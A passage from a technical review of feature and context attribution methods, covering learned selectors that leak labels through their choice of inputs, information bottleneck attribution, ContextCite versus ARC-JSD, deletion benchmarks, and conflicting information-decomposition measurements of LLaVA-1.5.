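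$$\mathbb E\big[\log q(y\mid m(x,s))-\lambda\,|s|\big]$$

where $|s|$ is the number of inputs shown and $\lambda$ is the price of each. L2X fixes the maximum number of inputs instead. After training, the selector explains a new case in a single pass, which is the appeal of amortisation.

The problem is that the mask can carry the answer. Suppose classes A and B are equally common, and pixels 1 and 2 are the same blank grey in every image. The selector works out the class from the full image and shows pixel 1 for A and pixel 2 for B. With $X_S$ for the values shown, the predictor receives

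$$I(S,X_S;Y)=I(S;Y)+I(X_S;Y\mid S)=1+0\ \text{bits}$$

The predictor is always right, and the explanation attributes its predictions to two pixels that carry no information. The choice of one pixel from the 784 in a small digit image can convey up to 9.6 bits, while distinguishing ten digits takes only 3.3. A selector for a vision-language model could show an image patch for every "yes" and a word for every "no". A researcher who counted the selections would conclude that the "yes" answers came from the picture.

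Such a selector breaks the condition stated in *Explaining by Removing* (2020). L2X's score has its information-theoretic meaning only if the predictor returns the true probability of $y$ given the values shown and the original model returns the true probability given the whole input.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that when the label is a function of the input and there are at least as many inputs as classes, the best solution to the joint objective selects at most one input. They also proved that the objective favours leaving out inputs that only decide which other inputs matter. In their synthetic tests, one variable determined which of two formulas produced the label. L2X selected this variable in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%.

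Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random masks that show each input with probability one half, regardless of the image, so the mask carries no information about the label. The selector then has to find inputs whose values help this predictor. REAL-X selected the switching variable every time. EVAL-X checks any explainer by training a separate evaluator on random masks and giving it the explainer's selections.

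The next table shows the results on handwritten digits. BASE-X is REAL-X with joint training restored, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the random masks.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor (%) | Accuracy with EVAL-X (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

L2X falls to about chance accuracy. The researchers chose the smallest selection that kept each method's accuracy within 5% of a full model's, which favoured L2X's most extreme setting, a single pixel. The evaluator had trained on masks that showed around 392 pixels, so its single-pixel result is an extrapolation. But no single pixel could distinguish ten digits, so the conclusion about L2X still holds. INVASE instead scored low because it selected much the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor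 optimisation.

On chest X-rays, L2X, INVASE and BASE-X scored between 52% and 54% with EVAL-X, on a task where guessing gives about 50%. Two radiologists ranked explanations from these three methods and REAL-X for 50 X-rays, shown in no fixed order. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, well ahead of BASE-X at 2.29.

### Leaks that random masks miss

EVAL-X can still be gamed. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) built explanations of film reviews by picking words associated with a model's predicted label, using nothing else from the model. These explanations passed the EVAL-X test at every length from 10 to 100 tokens.

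For example, suppose half of all reviews are negative. "Dull" appears in 60% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, "excellent" does the reverse, and the two words occur independently within each class. A review that contains both is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the pair gives no information about the label. But a selector that knows the label can show the evaluator only "dull" if the review is negative and only "excellent" if it is positive, and the evaluator then classifies all these reviews correctly.

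In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) define the leak as a conditional dependence, in which the choice of inputs helps to predict the label beyond what the values of those inputs reveal. An explanation with this dependence "encodes". The definition covers both examples. The choice of grey pixels fully reveals the label, although their values carry no information about it. In the film reviews, the presence of "dull" makes a negative label 67% likely, and the selector's decision to show it raises this to 83%. Puli and colleagues also report that explanations written by a large language model encode.

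### What each control detects

| Control | Contamination it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | A component flexible enough to learn arbitrary rules | Rules that are easier to learn than random ones |
| Random weights in the studied model | Scores that come from the inputs or the architecture | Errors that arise only with trained activations |
| Shuffled pairs | Sampling bias, memorised samples | Rules the estimator computes itself, errors from grouped batches |
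| Held-out data | Memorised samples | Memorised words or images that recur in the test set |
| Varied capacity | Scores that depend on the size of the probe or critic | Errors common to every size |
| Random masks | Labels hidden in the positions of the selected inputs | Values chosen to match a known label |

The lamp example shows why shuffling is not enough. An estimator that itself combines the stored picture and question gives 1 bit of synergy on the real data and 0 on shuffled data, so it passes the shuffling test. If an untrained model also preserves both inputs, the estimator will give 1 bit for that model too, which shows that the score doesn't depend on anything the model learned. A difference between trained and untrained models is harder to interpret, because training may only have made the two inputs easier to read.

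A more precise version of this control retrains the studied model so that a known feature is useful in one case and useless in another. *Feature salience* (2026) did this with watermarks on images. Every attribution method in the study gave watermarked regions much more importance, whether or not the model had learned to rely on them. A simple edge filter that doesn't use the model showed the same shift. Reversing the numerical coding of brightness left the pictures and the models' accuracy essentially unchanged but altered some of the attributions. Gradient-based methods of this kind train no network to compute the score, so training-free attributions need controls too.

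Held-out data is the most common of these controls and the easiest to overrate. Hewitt and Liang's probe reached 92.8% accuracy on random tags in sentences outside the training set, which was possible because most of the words had appeared in training. Keeping some words out of the training set would have removed that advantage. The equivalent for a vision-language model is to split the data by image, so that no image appears in both sets.

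Varying capacity is most informative when the score stops changing, but the score can still be wrong at that point, as with the additive critic on XOR. *MEDALLION* (2026) warns of a related problem with trained decoders: attributions based on reconstructing the input can mix what an embedding preserves with what the decoder can recover. It suggests checking for this by comparing attributions for features the decoder reconstructs well with those for features it reconstructs badly.

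## Direct comparisons of attribution methods with and without training

A direct comparison gives a trained method and a training-free one the same task, whereas the controls in the previous section test one method at a time. Researchers have made such comparisons on three tasks: scoring the regions of an image, tracing a language model's answer to passages in its context, and evaluating attributions by deleting features. In all three, the methods also differ in ways other than training.

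### Noise as a measure of information

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, introduced information bottleneck attribution (IBA). They take a frozen image classifier, choose one layer, and mix each activation $R$ in that layer with noise:

$$Z=\lambda R+(1-\lambda)\,\epsilon$$

The noise $\epsilon$ has the same mean and variance as the activation. At $\lambda=1$ the activation passes unchanged, and at $\lambda=0$ only noise gets through. IBA looks for the values of $\lambda$ that let through as little information as possible while the classifier still predicts the target class. It minimises

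$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{CE}+\beta\,\mathcal L_I,\qquad \mathcal L_I=\mathbb E_R\big[D\big(P(Z\mid R)\,\|\,Q(Z)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathcal L_{CE}$ is the log loss for the target class and $\beta$ sets the price of information. $Q$ treats the activations as independent Gaussians with their original means and variances. The heatmap shows the information that survives at each position, summed over channels.

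The exact information $I(R;Z)$ would have $P(Z)$, the true distribution of the noisy activations, in place of $Q(Z)$. Nobody can compute $P(Z)$ for a real network, but the cost of replacing it is known:

$$\mathcal L_I-I(R;Z)=D\big(P(Z)\,\|\,Q(Z)\big)\ge 0$$

A method that minimises information needs an upper bound on it, and $\mathcal L_I$ is one. Wen and colleagues point out that minimising a lower bound such as InfoNCE doesn't guarantee that the true information falls.

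For a single Gaussian activation with $\lambda=1/2$, the true information is 0.5 bits and the bound is 0.64 bits. The bound is 0.14 bits too high because the mixture has half the original variance, while $Q$ has the full variance.

The bound holds for the average over images. For a single image, the same $\lambda=1/2$ gives 0.46 bits if the activation is at its mean and 2.1 bits if it is three standard deviations away, so unusual activations get higher scores. The absolute scale is also uncertain. Schulz and colleagues start with $\lambda\approx0.993$, for which their formula gives an average of 5.0 nats per activation, but they report 2.5, which the formula would give if the variance of the noise, rather than its standard deviation, shrank in proportion to $1-\lambda$.

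A score of zero means that the classifier can do without a region, though it may still use that region. Schulz and colleagues note that if a picture contains several objects of the same class, the bottleneck may discard some of them.

### One mask per image, or one network for all

Schulz and colleagues find $\lambda$ in two ways. One, the Per-Sample Bottleneck, fits a new mask to each image in ten gradient steps, with ten noisy copies per step. It trains no neural network and shares nothing between images, but it fits about 400,000 values of $\lambda$ per image in ResNet-50, so it falls between the trained and training-free methods.

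The Readout Bottleneck is fully trained. A small network with three convolutional layers learns to predict $\lambda$ from the classifier's activations at several depths, using the whole ImageNet training set.

The table compares the two methods with gradient-based methods that require no fitting. To compute the deletion score, the researchers replace 8×8 image tiles with a constant, once from most to least relevant and once in the reverse order, and measure the area between the two curves of the classifier's output. The box score is the share of the highest-scored pixels that fall inside a box around the object.

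| Method | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Box, ResNet-50 | Box, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBA, fitted per image | 0.572 | 0.582 | 0.620 | 0.593 |
| IBA, trained readout | 0.536 | 0.490 | 0.484 | 0.437 |
| GuidedGrad-CAM | 0.565 | 0.555 | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.491 | 0.460 | 0.388 | 0.373 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.401 | 0.420 | 0.372 | 0.396 |
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

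The per-image version beats the trained one in every column. Its narrow lead over GuidedGrad-CAM in the deletion columns is less convincing, because Schulz and colleagues tuned IBA's settings on the deletion score but gave the other methods the settings their authors had suggested. IBA's lead is much larger on the box score, which was not used for tuning.

Schulz and colleagues report cost in passes through the classifier rather than in seconds. A heatmap takes 100 passes with the per-image version and one with the readout network, once it is trained. Training is expensive, though. Ten epochs on ImageNet's 1.28 million images come to 12.8 million passes, so the readout network saves computation only after roughly 130,000 heatmaps. (The appendix gives ten epochs and the main text gives 20, which would double this number.)

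The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing a network across images. The two versions put the bottleneck in different layers, and in ResNet-50 the readout version's bottleneck is a whole block earlier. The per-image version also uses the target class to fit the mask, while the readout network gets no label for a new image. With the noise in place, ResNet-50's accuracy rises from 76.0% to 98.4% under the per-image masks and falls to 66.0% under the readout masks. Schulz and colleagues explain the rise as the removal of evidence against the correct class. But a mask fitted to a known class can also encode that class, as the learned selectors in the previous section did.

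Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, applied the per-image version of IBA to BERT. On film reviews, deleting the 11% of tokens with the highest IBA scores lowered the probability of the target class by 0.229. The drop was 0.090 for integrated gradients and 0.038 for LIME, which fits a simple model to random deletions. On news articles, IBA came last, with a drop of 0.029 against 0.036 for integrated gradients and 0.033 for LIME. They put the bottleneck after layer 9, one of three layers that did best in the same deletion test on film reviews, so IBA's large lead there may partly reflect that choice. Attention has also mixed information between tokens by layer 9, so a score at one position may belong to a word elsewhere.

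Two later methods extend IBA to CLIP, a model that embeds images and captions in one space. M2IB, from 2023, replaces the classification loss with the similarity between the image and caption embeddings, so it needs no class label. The Narrowing Information Bottleneck (NIB) removes the random noise that makes IBA's maps vary slightly between runs, so it gives the same map every time. Both methods work on one image-caption pair at a time, so they provide no evidence for the comparison with a shared network.

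### Removing one sentence or many

Language models often answer from documents supplied in the prompt, and a user may want to know which sentence an answer came from. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, estimate this from random removals:

1. Keep each sentence with probability one half, and compute the probability that the model gives its original answer from what is left.
2. Repeat this 32 to 256 times.
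3. Convert each probability $p$ to its log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and fit a linear model that predicts the log odds from which sentences were present.
4. Use each sentence's weight as its score.

An answer usually depends on only a few sentences, so the linear model uses a penalty (LASSO) that sets most weights to zero. In one example, 32 removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, fit nothing. Their method, ARC-JSD, removes one sentence at a time and compares the model's predictions for each token of the answer with and without that sentence. The measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

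$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12D(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12D(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's predictions for a token with and without a sentence is the mutual information between the token and a fair coin that decides whether the sentence is present, so it can't exceed 1 bit per token. Suppose the model gives the single-token answer "1918" a probability of 90% with the full context, and the remaining probability is always on one other token. The divergence is 0.53 bits if removing a sentence lowers the probability of "1918" to 10%, but only 0.004 bits if removing it lowers the probability to 85%.

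The divergence has no sign, so a misleading sentence whose removal raises the answer's probability from 10% to 90% also scores 0.53 bits, while ContextCite would give it a negative weight.

Li and colleagues add up the divergences over the answer's tokens and give the unit as bits, but some published scores are too large to be in bits. They list a score of 41.86 for one sentence used to support the answer "Amos and Wilfrid Ayre." Each token can add at most one bit, so that score would require at least 42 tokens, but the answer has only 22 characters. The scores may still rank the sentences correctly.

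The next table averages their results over four language models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Accuracy is the share of answers for which the relevant sentence ranked first.

| Dataset | Sentences per context | ContextCite accuracy (%) | ARC-JSD accuracy (%) | ContextCite runs | ARC-JSD runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA | 4.8 | 74.9 | 80.6 | 256 | 6 |
| HotpotQA | 51.1 | 62.1 | 75.0 | 256 | 52 |
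| MuSiQue | 93.6 | 56.9 | 70.2 | 256 | 95 |

ARC-JSD was more accurate than ContextCite for every model on every dataset, and up to three times as fast. The speed advantage depends on using 256 runs for ContextCite. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that 32 runs already matched or beat their baselines, including single removal, although they judged methods by how well the scores predicted the effect of removals. With 32 runs, ContextCite would need about a third as much compute as ARC-JSD on MuSiQue.

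A shortage of samples can't explain why ContextCite is less accurate on TyDi QA, where the contexts are very short. Five sentences have only 32 possible subsets, so 256 random draws cover nearly all of them several times.

Neither ARC-JSD nor ContextCite trains a neural network. ContextCite fits a small surrogate, while ARC-JSD directly measures the effect of removing each sentence. Comparing them doesn't isolate this difference, because they also differ in two other ways. ARC-JSD uses the full distribution over tokens, while ContextCite uses only the probability of the original answer. On MuSiQue, ARC-JSD leaves about 93 of 94 sentences in place, while ContextCite keeps about 47, which often leaves a disjointed text unlike anything the model would normally receive. Using the answer's log odds both to score single removals and to fit the surrogate would remove the difference in what the methods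 measure.

### Two passages that state the same fact

Suppose passages A and B both state the answer. The model gives it a probability of 99% if it sees either passage and 1% if it sees neither. Removing either passage alone leaves the probability at 99%, so both score zero under single removal.

Random removals sometimes remove both passages. The log odds are 4.6 when A, B or both are present, and −4.6 when neither is. Averaged over B, they are 4.6 when A is present and 0 when it is absent, so a linear fit without the penalty gives A a weight of 4.6, and B gets the same weight by symmetry.

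Now suppose that each passage holds half of what the model needs, and the probability is 99% only when both are present.

| Score for each passage | Both state the same fact | The answer needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Single removal, JSD (bits) | 0 | 0.92 |
| Linear surrogate (log odds) | 4.6 | 4.6 |

Single removal can't distinguish a redundant passage from an irrelevant one. The linear surrogate credits both copies of a redundant passage but can't distinguish redundancy from synergy. Running both methods would separate those two cases in this example.

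The surrogate's advantage shrinks as the number of copies grows, because a random half of the context rarely omits every copy. Each copy's weight falls from 2.3 with three copies to 0.57 with five, and the penalty may then reduce it to zero.

Li and colleagues propose treating an answer as unsupported by the context when every sentence scores below 0.02 bits. If the context contained the same fact twice, this rule would label the answer unsupported even if the model took it from one of the copies.

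Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, found that 19.5% of test questions about long documents had a copy of a required fact outside the location marked as correct. They took questions that four models had answered correctly, hid either the marked location or every known copy, and recorded how often the answer stayed correct.

| Model | Questions | Survives, marked location hidden (%) | Survives, all known copies hidden (%) |
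|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2 | 31.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9 | 30.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0 | 20.0 |

The samples are small and a language model made the annotations, with human reviewers checking 60 questions. The gap of 41 to 56 points is still large enough to matter. Yuan and colleagues also point out that hiding all copies shows whether the answer depends on the fact, but not which copy the model read.

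The model's memory can act as another copy of the information, which remains when text is removed from the prompt. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tests whether removal can distinguish claims that came from the context from those that came from memory. It measures AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random claim of one kind above a random claim of the other, which is 0.5 for guessing. Across six models, single removal scored between 0.541 and 0.667, and removing the whole context scored between 0.619 and 0.751. On Qwen2.5-7B, ContextCite with 64 removals per claim scored 0.507 (95% interval 0.413 to 0.605), against 0.541 for single removal. The interval is wide enough that this result doesn't favour either method.

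*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compares four attribution methods by their effect on whether the model answers correctly. The score combines how much of the context's benefit remains with only the top $k$ passages and how much is lost without them. AttriBoT approximates the effect of removing one passage at a time, TracLLM adds a search for long contexts, and TokenShapley works token by token. These are the results for Llama 3 8B.

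| Method | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| AttriBoT | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| TracLLM | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| TokenShapley | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

A different method scores best at each $k$, though some of this may be noise. Both measurements behind the scores of ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM are always multiples of one eighth, which suggests that they are ratios of small differences in accuracy. Neither of these independent comparisons includes ARC-JSD, so the evidence for its lead over ContextCite comes from the tests by Li and colleagues.

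### Deleting features, with and without retraining

The deletion scores for IBA came from a frozen classifier that had not been trained on images with blank tiles. When its output falls, the cause may be the missing information or the unfamiliar look of the image. ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2018, avoids this problem. It deletes the highest-scored pixels from every image in the dataset, trains a new network on the modified images, and measures its accuracy. A large drop in accuracy counts in the attribution method's favour.

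Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CERD*, summarise ROAR's main finding that many common methods did no better than a random choice of pixels. These included guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, although both are far above random in the deletion columns of the IBA table. Only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine gradients from many noisy copies of an image, beat random deletion.

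One reason to doubt this ranking is that the shape of the deleted area can reveal the class, as the choice of grey pixel did in the previous section. If an ideal attribution method marks exactly the strokes in pictures of the digits 0 and 1, replacing those strokes with grey leaves a grey 0 or a grey 1. The retrained network can still classify every picture, so the ideal method would score as useless under ROAR. The same leak can make a poor method score well when the test deletes the least relevant pixels first, because accuracy then stays high whichever pixels remain.

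Retraining also changes the model being tested. Suppose each image contains both an object and a watermark that reveal the class, and the original classifier uses only the watermark. A correct attribution marks the watermark as important. Once the watermark is removed, the original classifier can only guess, but a retrained one learns to use the object and loses no accuracy. ROAR therefore measures the usable information left in the dataset, including any information in the shape of the mask, rather than what the original classifier relied on.

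ROAD (remove and debias), which Rong and colleagues proposed in 2022, keeps the classifier frozen and replaces each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. If two adjacent pixels are missing from a single row between values of 10 and 40, each new value must be the average of the values beside it, which gives 20 and 30 before the noise is added. The filled-in picture looks more natural than one with grey holes, and it is harder to tell which pixels were deleted. Rong and colleagues report that ROAD uses up to 99% less computation than retraining and makes the rankings from different versions of the deletion test agree better.

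Evaluating heatmaps with a frozen classifier still has weaknesses. In the IBA table, guided backpropagation has a higher deletion score than integrated gradients on both networks. Yet when Schulz and colleagues randomized a large part of the classifier's weights, guided backpropagation's heatmaps changed little. The method tends to highlight edges, and deleting edges can disrupt a classifier whether or not the heatmap reflects what the classifier learned.

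ROAR and ROAD differ in how they fill the deleted pixels and in whether they retrain, so a difference between their rankings may not be due to retraining alone. An experiment to isolate the effect of retraining would retrain a network on images filled with ROAD's method and compare its ranking with the frozen classifier's on the same images.

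## One vision-language model measured by several estimators

Three studies measured LLaVA-1.5-7B, and their results appear to conflict. On GQA, a set of questions about photographs, Amit and colleagues gave the text a score of 57.9% and the image 42.1%. On six GQA tasks, Wu and colleagues found that about 82% of the information at the last layer was unique to language and 6% was unique to vision. Xiu and colleagues retrained the model with its original recipe and found that synergy was its largest component by the end of training. They published LLaVA-1.5's values only as charts, so only the pattern of their results can be compared with the other studies.

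| | Amit and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Xiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | GQA | Six GQA tasks, correctly answered questions only | MMBench, POPE, Reefknot, PMC-VQA |
| Sources | Text and image embeddings | Activations at question and image positions | Text and image embeddings at the input |
| Layer of the headline score | Not stated | Last | Final output |
| Pooling | Not stated | Mean over positions | Mean over positions |
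| Target | Clustered output embeddings | Task label, or the logit of the correct answer | Probabilities of the answer options |
| Estimator | K-means and Sinkhorn | PID Flow | BATCH |
| Redundancy | Bertschinger definition | Smaller of the two single-source values | Bertschinger definition |
| Reported as | Share of the unique information | Bits and share of the total | Bits and share of the total |

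### Putting the scores on one scale

The last difference is the easiest to remove. Amit and colleagues' score divides each modality's unique information by the total for both modalities. The same calculation on the average bits that Wu and colleagues report gives the text 18.05 of 19.45 bits, or 93%. The gap between the two studies is then 35 percentage points.

| GQA task | Language-unique (bits) | Vision-unique (bits) | Redundancy (bits) | Synergy (bits) | Synergy, share of total | Text share of unique information |
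|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose attribute | 14.18 | 2.01 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 9.0% | 88% |
| Choose category | 15.40 | 5.31 | 7.74 | 3.54 | 11.1% | 74% |
| Choose relation | 18.83 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 3.2% | 97% |
| Compare attributes | 24.54 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 3.2% | 100% |
| Logical selection | 12.62 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 2.6% | 96% |
| Query attribute | 22.70 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 2.5% | 100% |
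| Average | 18.05 | 1.40 | 1.55 | 1.28 | 5.7% | 93% |

The last two columns are calculated from the printed bits. Synergy exceeds 2% on every task, which contradicts the claim by Wu and colleagues that it stays below 2% at the last layer. The lowest text share is 74%, well above the maximum of 59.2% that Amit and colleagues report for LLaVA-1.5 on any dataset.

This scale leaves out synergy, so it can't show the main result of Xiu and colleagues. In one of their examples, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B has 0.74 bits of language-unique information, 0.33 bits of synergy and no vision-unique information. Its text share would be 100%, although the image clearly matters to the answer. They find little vision-unique information in most models, so a model with high synergy would usually look like one that doesn't use the image.

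### Differences in what the studies measured

Synergy at the input can become language-unique information when the sources are taken from a later layer. Suppose a model answers the lamp questions correctly. Its input embeddings carry 1 bit of synergy about the answer. By a late layer, attention may have brought the lamp's state to the question positions, where the answer can then be computed. The image comes before the question in LLaVA's prompt, so the image positions cannot attend to the question and carry no information about the answer by themselves. The whole bit is now unique to language. Input embeddings would therefore give 100% synergy and last-layer activations 100% language-unique information, even if both estimates were exact.

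The form of the answer also affects how much of the information comes from language. GQA's "choose" questions, which make up three of the six tasks, name two possible answers. If 32 answers are equally common overall, the answer has 5 bits of entropy, and a question that names two of them leaves 1 bit to come from the picture. Language then supplies 80% of the information, even for a model that always uses the picture. On MMBench the target is an option letter, and the question usually gives little reason to prefer B over C, so almost all the information about the letter requires the picture as well as the question.

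Wu and colleagues describe their target as the task label, while the other two studies use the model's output. These targets differ less than the descriptions suggest, because Wu and colleagues keep only questions that the model answers correctly, so the label and the model's answer are the same. This selection also excludes every case in which the model fails to use the picture properly.

The image-only condition in Xiu and colleagues' method has a more serious problem. To measure what the image contributes alone, they replace all the text embeddings with noise, which removes the question and the answer options. No model can then pick the right letter except by chance. In their published Reefknot example, all four models assign each letter a probability of 25%. If the image alone carries no information about the answer, redundancy and vision-unique information must both be zero, and everything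 the image adds to the question counts as synergy. Their finding that vision-unique information is consistently small therefore follows largely from the setup.

Some of the vision-unique information that remains may be spurious. Two of the four models in the same example, Gemma3-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, have 0.57 and 0.60 bits of it even though their image-only predictions are uniform. This is probably because a uniform prediction differs from the model's average distribution of answers, and the formula counts that difference as information. The redundancy on POPE, which asks whether an object is in the picture, should be treated with similar caution. Xiu and colleagues suggest that the image and the object's name can each confirm that the object is present, but the image-only run doesn't tell the model which object to look for.

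Results from Fang and colleagues fit this explanation. They also use BATCH, but with models that process video and audio, and they keep the question in place when they remove either stream. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, on questions designed to need both streams, they report 1.42 bits unique to video, 0.65 unique to audio and only 0.32 of synergy, so vision-unique information is the largest component. The models and data differ from those of Xiu and colleagues, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the difference is in the direction that keeping the question would produce.

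### Differences that the estimators could cause

Differences in setup could explain much of the contrast between last-layer language dominance and high synergy. The 35-point gap between the two GQA studies is harder to explain. Amit and colleagues don't say which layer their score comes from. An early layer would give the image a larger share, since Wu and colleagues find 2 to 8 bits of vision-unique information in early layers.

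The two estimators' tendencies would also produce a gap in this direction, because the count table's bias pulls the score towards 50/50 and PID Flow's minimum rule pushes it towards 100/0. To turn a 93/7 split into 58/42 on its own, the count table's bias would have to add about 2.2 times the true total of unique information to each modality. That is possible if the true total is small, but checking it would require the numbers of clusters and samples.

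The text shares that Amit and colleagues report are suspiciously close together, ranging only from 48.6% to 65.2% across four models and six datasets. On ScienceQA, they describe SmolVLM as more balanced and PaliGemma2 as more text-oriented, but the models' text shares are 53.30% and 53.29%, respectively. Putting a wrong word into captions, as the FOIL-COCO dataset does, changes LLaVA-1.5's text share from 58.5% to 58.7%. They take this stability as a sign that small changes in wording don't alter the overall balance, but a score dominated by bias would be equally stable.

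BATCH may contribute less to the disagreement than its complexity suggests. Xiu and colleagues tried mean, last-position and maximum pooling of the embeddings for four models. They also tried confidence thresholds of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, replacing any prediction below the threshold with a uniform one.

| Model | Synergy on MMBench, three poolings (bits) | Synergy on MMBench, three thresholds (bits) |
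|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.112 in all | 1.112 in all |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 1.088 in all | 1.088 in all |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.167–0.173 | 0.167 in all |
| Cambrian-34B | 0.630–0.637 | 0.606–0.630 |

On PMC-VQA, a set of medical questions, the language-unique values were identical to three decimals for all four models under every setting. The paper presents this as robustness, but a more specific explanation is that the pooled vectors affect the score only through the network that searches for $I^*$. If the image alone carries no information, $I^*$ equals the information in the text alone, whatever the vectors contain. Synergy is then the difference between two averages of the model's predictions, with and without the image. The trained network can do little to distort such a score, but the score also reveals little about the internal vectors.

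There is little evidence on random variation. Xiu and colleagues report no test with different random seeds, and their ablations don't include LLaVA-1.5. Wu and colleagues say they checked stability by training repeatedly, but they report no numbers for this check or for their tests of other pooling rules and thresholds. Two of their tables list the turning points of LLaVA-1.5's curves, with some differences. On the relation task, language-unique information reaches its low point at layer 11 in one table and layer 8 in the other, and several other entries differ by one layer.

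Over three seeds, Fang and colleagues report a standard deviation in synergy of 0.02 to 0.04 bits for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MMStar, another multiple-choice benchmark, after different kinds of fine-tuning. This spread includes variation from the fine-tuning as well as the estimator's error, because the seeds cover both. Before fine-tuning, synergy was 1.15 bits, close to the 1.112 bits that Xiu and colleagues found for the same model on MMBench. Fang and colleagues also tested 20 vision-language models on six benchmarks and found patterns broadly consistent with the earlier study. This is useful evidence that others can reproduce the results, but it doesn't rule out an error common to both studies, because they use the same estimator and remove inputs in almost the same way.

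None of the three LLaVA-1.5 studies ran a second estimator on its own activations. To separate the causes of the published gaps, a researcher could run all three estimators on one saved set of image vectors, question vectors and answers, using the same definition of redundancy. If the estimates agreed, that would mean the gaps came from the setups. If they still differed, running each estimator on shuffled answers would show how much of the difference was sampling bias.

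### Three curves for the same layers

The three studies also followed LLaVA through its layers, and their curves have different shapes.

| Study | Data | Vision-unique | Language-unique | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amit and colleagues | ScienceQA | Stable | Stable, slightly above vision | Fluctuates |
| Wu and colleagues | GQA | Highest at layers 0–1, then falls | Rises sharply from about layer 19 | Small throughout |
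| Xiu and colleagues | MMBench, PMC-VQA | Small throughout | Climbs to a plateau, then drops at the last layer | Rises in the middle, jumps at the last layer |

The last two rows give opposite results for the end of the network, but they come from nearly opposite experiments. Wu and colleagues keep the target fixed and take their sources from each layer in turn. Xiu and colleagues keep the embeddings as the sources and change the target by applying the model's output head to each layer. This technique, called the logit lens, shows what the model would answer if it stopped at that layer. In the lamp example, the first method would show language-unique information rising as the model computes the answer at the question positions, while the second would show synergy rising as the correct answer reaches the output.

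The logit lens can also introduce artifacts into the curve. The output head was trained to decode only the last layer, so it may decode earlier ones incorrectly. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, the intermediate predictions were so poor that Xiu and colleagues left both models out of the main layer comparison. If an early layer puts little probability on the answer letters, the confidence threshold makes its prediction uniform, and its measured information disappears. The jump at the last layer, which they describe as a decisive fusion of the modalities, might therefore be partly due to the output head starting to decode correctly there.

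Wu and colleagues repeated their analysis on LLaVA-1.6-7B, and its curves had an average correlation of 0.96 with those of LLaVA-1.5. Language-unique information made up 80.7% of the total at the last layer, compared with 82.0% in LLaVA-1.5. Wu and colleagues conclude that the pattern isn't an artefact of one model. However, the two models share an image encoder, a depth of 32 layers and closely related language models. An estimator that responds to some change in layer geometry common to both models would also give matching curves.

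### Damaging the inputs

A simple way to test an attribution score is to damage one input and check whether its share falls. Amit and colleagues did this in three ways but did not name the model or dataset.

| Input | Image share | Text share |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.6% | 57.4% |
| Noise added to the image | 44.9% | 55.1% |
| Text replaced with Lorem Ipsum | 47.7% | 52.3% |
| Words in random order | 38.8% | 61.2% |

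Two of the three shares moved the wrong way, with noise raising the image's share and scrambled words raising the text's. Amit and colleagues write that dummy text also increased reliance on the text, but their table shows that the text's share fell by 5.1 points.

That fall is much too small if every sample received the same filler. The text would be constant and could provide no information about the output, so the remaining 52.3% would have to come from sampling bias or copied image content. If the filler varied between samples, the model's output could depend on it, and some of the text-unique information would be real.

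The results for the damaged image are harder to interpret because the score is a ratio. An image share that rises from 42.6% to 44.9% could mean more image-unique information or less text-unique information. The noise also changes the model's output, which is the target of the decomposition. Reporting the four components in bits and testing them against a fixed set of outputs would remove both ambiguities.

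The printed text score for the question about who is wearing the dress doesn't match the paper's formula, and other PaliGemma examples from Amit and colleagues have the same problem. The table compares the printed text score with two values calculated from the printed components.

| Question about | Redundancy | Text-unique | Image-unique | Text score by the paper's formula | Redundancy ÷ (redundancy + text-unique) | Printed text score |
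|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An overcast sky | 0.3466 | 0.3465 | 0.857 | 28.8% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| A dress | 0.3635 | 0.2772 | 0.857 | 24.4% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| A utensil | 0.432 | 0.399 | 0.9464 | 29.7% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| A surfer | 0.3696 | 0.6308 | 0.5241 | 54.6% | 36.9% | 36.9% |
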